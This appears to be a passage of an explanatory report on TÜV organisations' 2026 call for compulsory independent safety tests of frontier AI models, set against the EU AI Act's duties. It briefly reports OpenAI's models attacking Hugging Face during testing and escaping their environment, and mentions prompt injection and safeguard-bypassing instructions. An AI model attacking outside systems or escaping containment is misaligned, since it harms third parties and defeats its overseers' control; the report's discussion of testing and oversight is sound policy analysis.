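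The result also applies only to the system the testers examined. Many companies build their products on another firm's general-purpose model, which that firm may replace with a new version at short notice. The MISSION KI standard has a rule for when a result lapses. The TÜV programme needs one too, but a strict rule could force a company to pay for new tests several times a year.

Testing a specific use helps least with the general-purpose models themselves, because they have no single use and the most capable ones can do things their developers did not foresee. TÜV AI.Lab and the TÜV-Verband cover these models in a separate joint white paper, which the association presents in *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*.

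## The call for independent tests of the most capable AI models, autumn 2026

For years, the TÜV companies' political demands concerned AI in products and services. In May 2026, the TÜV-Verband's entry in parliament's lobby register still singled out high-risk systems in fields such as medicine and transport. That autumn, the association and TÜV AI.Lab extended their demands to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

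### The demand of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, the news item *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) reported that the TÜV wanted independent safety tests for language models such as ChatGPT before their release. The TÜV did not consider it enough to involve testers only during development.

Four days later, the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of especially powerful models before they reach the market. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, said recent safety incidents had shown the dangers of new models. Stenkamp has a business interest in the subject. As chief executive of TÜV Nord, one of the lab's owners, he had earlier presented the company's plans for testing language models, according to heise online.

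The best-known incident of those months was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It supports the case for outside scrutiny, but a test just before release would have come too late to prevent it, because the attack happened while OpenAI was still testing the models.

The association left open whether authorities or independent testing organisations with a public mandate should do the testing. A public mandate might address the criticism that private testers depend on the providers whose systems they judge, but only if the state also chose and paid the testers. In Germany's compulsory car inspections, the car's owner chooses and pays the testing company. If AI developers could do the same, they would have an incentive to choose the most lenient tester.

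The association also wanted international agreements to lead to binding safety rules, and it asked politicians not to weaken the AI Act any further. The Council had approved the Digital Omnibus less than three months earlier. *KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026), an article published on the technology site ifun.de on 23 September, reported that Germany and many other states supported an international initiative for binding safety tests and independent audits of especially powerful models.

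### The white paper of November 2026

In early November, TÜV AI.Lab and the TÜV-Verband followed up with their joint white paper. According to the TÜV-Verband, they ask for independent tests, for Europe to build its own testing expertise, and for an internationally binding safety framework. These are the two organisations' positions, not necessarily Weindauer's personal views.

manage it's *Frontier-KI*, a summary dated 3 November, describes evaluations at three stages: during development, before release, and while the model is in operation. Testers would consider a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the real conditions of its use together.

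An example shows the reason for combining them. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on its own, to help run its network. A capability test might show that the underlying model can find unknown flaws in control software. A test of the safeguards would examine whether the model refuses to exploit such flaws, and whether a clever instruction can make it do so anyway. The testers would then have to examine what the agent is able to do in the control room, because a failure of the safeguards is much less dangerous if the agent can only suggest a switching operation to an engineer than if it can cut off a district by itself.

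For this last step, the lab and the association want to bring in testing bodies that know about safety in industrial plants, transport and energy supply. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because TÜV engineers have inspected equipment such as pressure valves for decades, while a specialist in language models may not know what happens when a valve opens at the wrong moment.

Evaluation in operation also makes sense, partly because developers update their models. The risk can change even when the model stays the same, for example when a grid operator gives its agent access to a second control system.

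The two organisations also argue that Germany and Europe should be able to judge the risks for themselves, including those of models built elsewhere. Most leading models come from American companies. If a developer or a foreign government finds a dangerous capability, European authorities may learn only what the finder chooses to share, although a European hospital or power station could suffer the consequences. But the think tank CEPA warns in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. Europe could avoid some of this overlap by training experts who can check other countries' results without repeating every test.

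The white paper proposes a new supervisory structure that would connect model evaluation with expertise from particular industries. In September, the association called for better market surveillance in the EU and more resources for the planned AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin and for the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models.

In June 2026, the TÜV-Verband welcomed the decision by Germany's National Security Council to set up the Berlin institute and called for close ties between research and practice. According to LawAI, a research organisation for law and AI, the institute is to provide scientific and technical expertise and help the government assess strategic risks. The government wants it to complement the AI Act's supervisory system, not duplicate it. The institute would therefore probably evaluate models and advise, while the AI Office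 enforced the law.

### What the AI Act already requires

The proposal is a political demand, and the EU has no general requirement that outsiders test frontier models. However, the consultancy Advisori explains in *KI-MIG decided* that providers of general-purpose models have had transparency and documentation duties since 2 August 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning especially powerful models above certain thresholds, have stricter duties.

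In the Act's original wording, the law presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. Article 55 then requires the provider to do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
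- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

None of these duties requires an outside test. The provider may hire outsiders for the adversarial testing or use its own staff. Providers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to bring in independent evaluators, but the code allows exceptions, for instance if a provider cannot find anyone qualified.

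The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. It may use this power if it lacks information about a provider's compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. A provider does not have to wait for such an evaluation before releasing a model.

| | AI Act, for models with systemic risk | TÜV proposals |
|---|---|---|
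| Who tests | The provider, with outside help if it wants | Authorities or independent testing organisations |
| Outside test before release | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Role of public authorities | They supervise and can order an evaluation | They test models or give others a mandate to do so |

### Whether TÜV companies have the skills

The TÜV companies have some relevant experience. TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) recommends penetration tests for firms that use language models in chatbots or automated decisions. In these tests, hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. TÜV SÜD (2025) also offers such tests and names two methods that criminals use: prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads, and model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

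These skills would help in testing a frontier model's safeguards. But a penetration tester mainly checks whether an attacker could misuse a customer's system, while a frontier evaluator must also find out whether the model could carry out an attack itself or teach someone to make a biological weapon. That takes biologists, security researchers and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model.

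The last skill matters because a poor tester will underestimate a model. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 2% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail and may conclude that it lacks the ability. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A criminal can easily make 50 attempts, and better tools might raise the model's success rate.

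Tests of frontier models also differ from most product tests in what they can show. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, points out that developers often check for dangerous capabilities they hope not to find, which does not verify that a model is safe or reliable. A lift inspector can measure whether the brakes hold a prescribed load, but a tester who finds no dangerous capability in a model can only report what the team tried and how hard it tried. People who know the TÜV from car inspections could easily overestimate what a pass means for an AI model.

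The TÜV companies' advantage lies more in procedure. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI products are largely in place, while researchers are still developing the tools and metrics. Both work at the German Accreditation Body and may be inclined to value procedure highly. Rules on independence and record-keeping would still be useful in a field where ITU found testing to be voluntary and poorly coordinated, but they cannot make up for a weak test. In June 2026, Juergens wrote that the TÜV still had to work out in the lab how to tell whether an AI deserves trust.

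Britain shows how much effort it takes to build a capable testing team. The British government's AI Security Institute writes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023 and has begun to set up joint testing with its American counterpart. According to CEPA, the institute hired leading staff from Google DeepMind and other labs, which helped it win the companies' trust. CEPA adds that government institutes have national security information that the developers lack. A private testing company would struggle to get such information and would have to compete with the developers for the same few specialists.

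The white paper proposes building up the missing expertise in Europe and combining model evaluation with the knowledge of industry testers. This is sensible, but it implies that Europe does not yet have enough of that expertise. For now, the TÜV companies are much better placed to judge an AI agent in a chemical plant than to judge whether the model behind it could help design a pathogen. The Berlin institute could take on the second task if the government gives it the staff and money.

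### Access to the models

Even skilled testers can do little with the chat window that customers use. Measuring what a model can do may require a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and understanding why it behaves as it does may require access to its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

TÜV-Verband's *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), written during the AI Act negotiations, said that notified bodies usually need full access to source code and to training or validation data. Such access is reasonable for a medical device trained on 20,000 X-ray images, because an expert can check a sample and see which kinds of patients are missing. It would help less with a frontier model, whose training data include a large part of the public internet. Testers would probably learn more from a version of the model without its safeguards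 and from the developer's own test records.

Developers have good reasons to be reluctant to share a model's weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards, so a testing body that held a copy would become a target for spies. It would also need an environment the model could not escape, which even OpenAI failed to provide in July. Testers could instead work on the developer's premises, but they would then depend on the developer for equipment and for an honest account of which version they were testing.

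The association's answer is to make testing a legal requirement, since a developer that must pass a test before release has to give the testers access. But a requirement to submit a model does not specify what testers can examine, and a developer could comply by offering little more than the public version. The Commission's existing power is more specific because it covers access to source code. The Commission could also appoint TÜV specialists as independent experts if they were qualified, so the TÜV companies could in principle gain experience with frontier models before any new law is passed.

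### Developers outside Europe

The EU can bind foreign developers that want to sell in Europe. A Japanese carmaker needs approval under European rules before it can sell a new car there, and the AI Act also applies to providers that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider that breaks the rules risks fines as high as those for high-risk systems, and the Commission can have its model withdrawn from the market. Lawmakers could add a compulsory test to these rules.

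That leverage depends on how much the developer wants to sell in Europe. A company might well release a new model elsewhere first if the European test took months and competitors abroad faced none. European firms would then have to wait for the best tools, including those for finding and repairing flaws in their own software, while criminals elsewhere could use the same model to attack them. A rule about sales would also not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own company. European testers would need the developer's consent or the help of its home government to carry out the evaluations during development that the white paper proposes.

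To solve this problem, the lab and the association demand an internationally binding framework. This is the right approach in principle, because common rules would remove the incentive to avoid Europe and spare developers the patchwork that CEPA fears. But the framework would have to include the United States and China to cover most frontier developers, and the support for an initiative that Ben reported in September is still far from a treaty.

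European governments could start with a smaller step. LawAI notes that joint statements with Britain and France suggest a role for the Berlin institute in the growing international network of such institutes. The network's members could agree on which evaluations they accept from one another, so that a developer would submit a model once, to the team best able to test it. European testers would still need enough expertise to spot a weak evaluation, but they could spend the rest of their time on the plants and hospitals where the model will be used.
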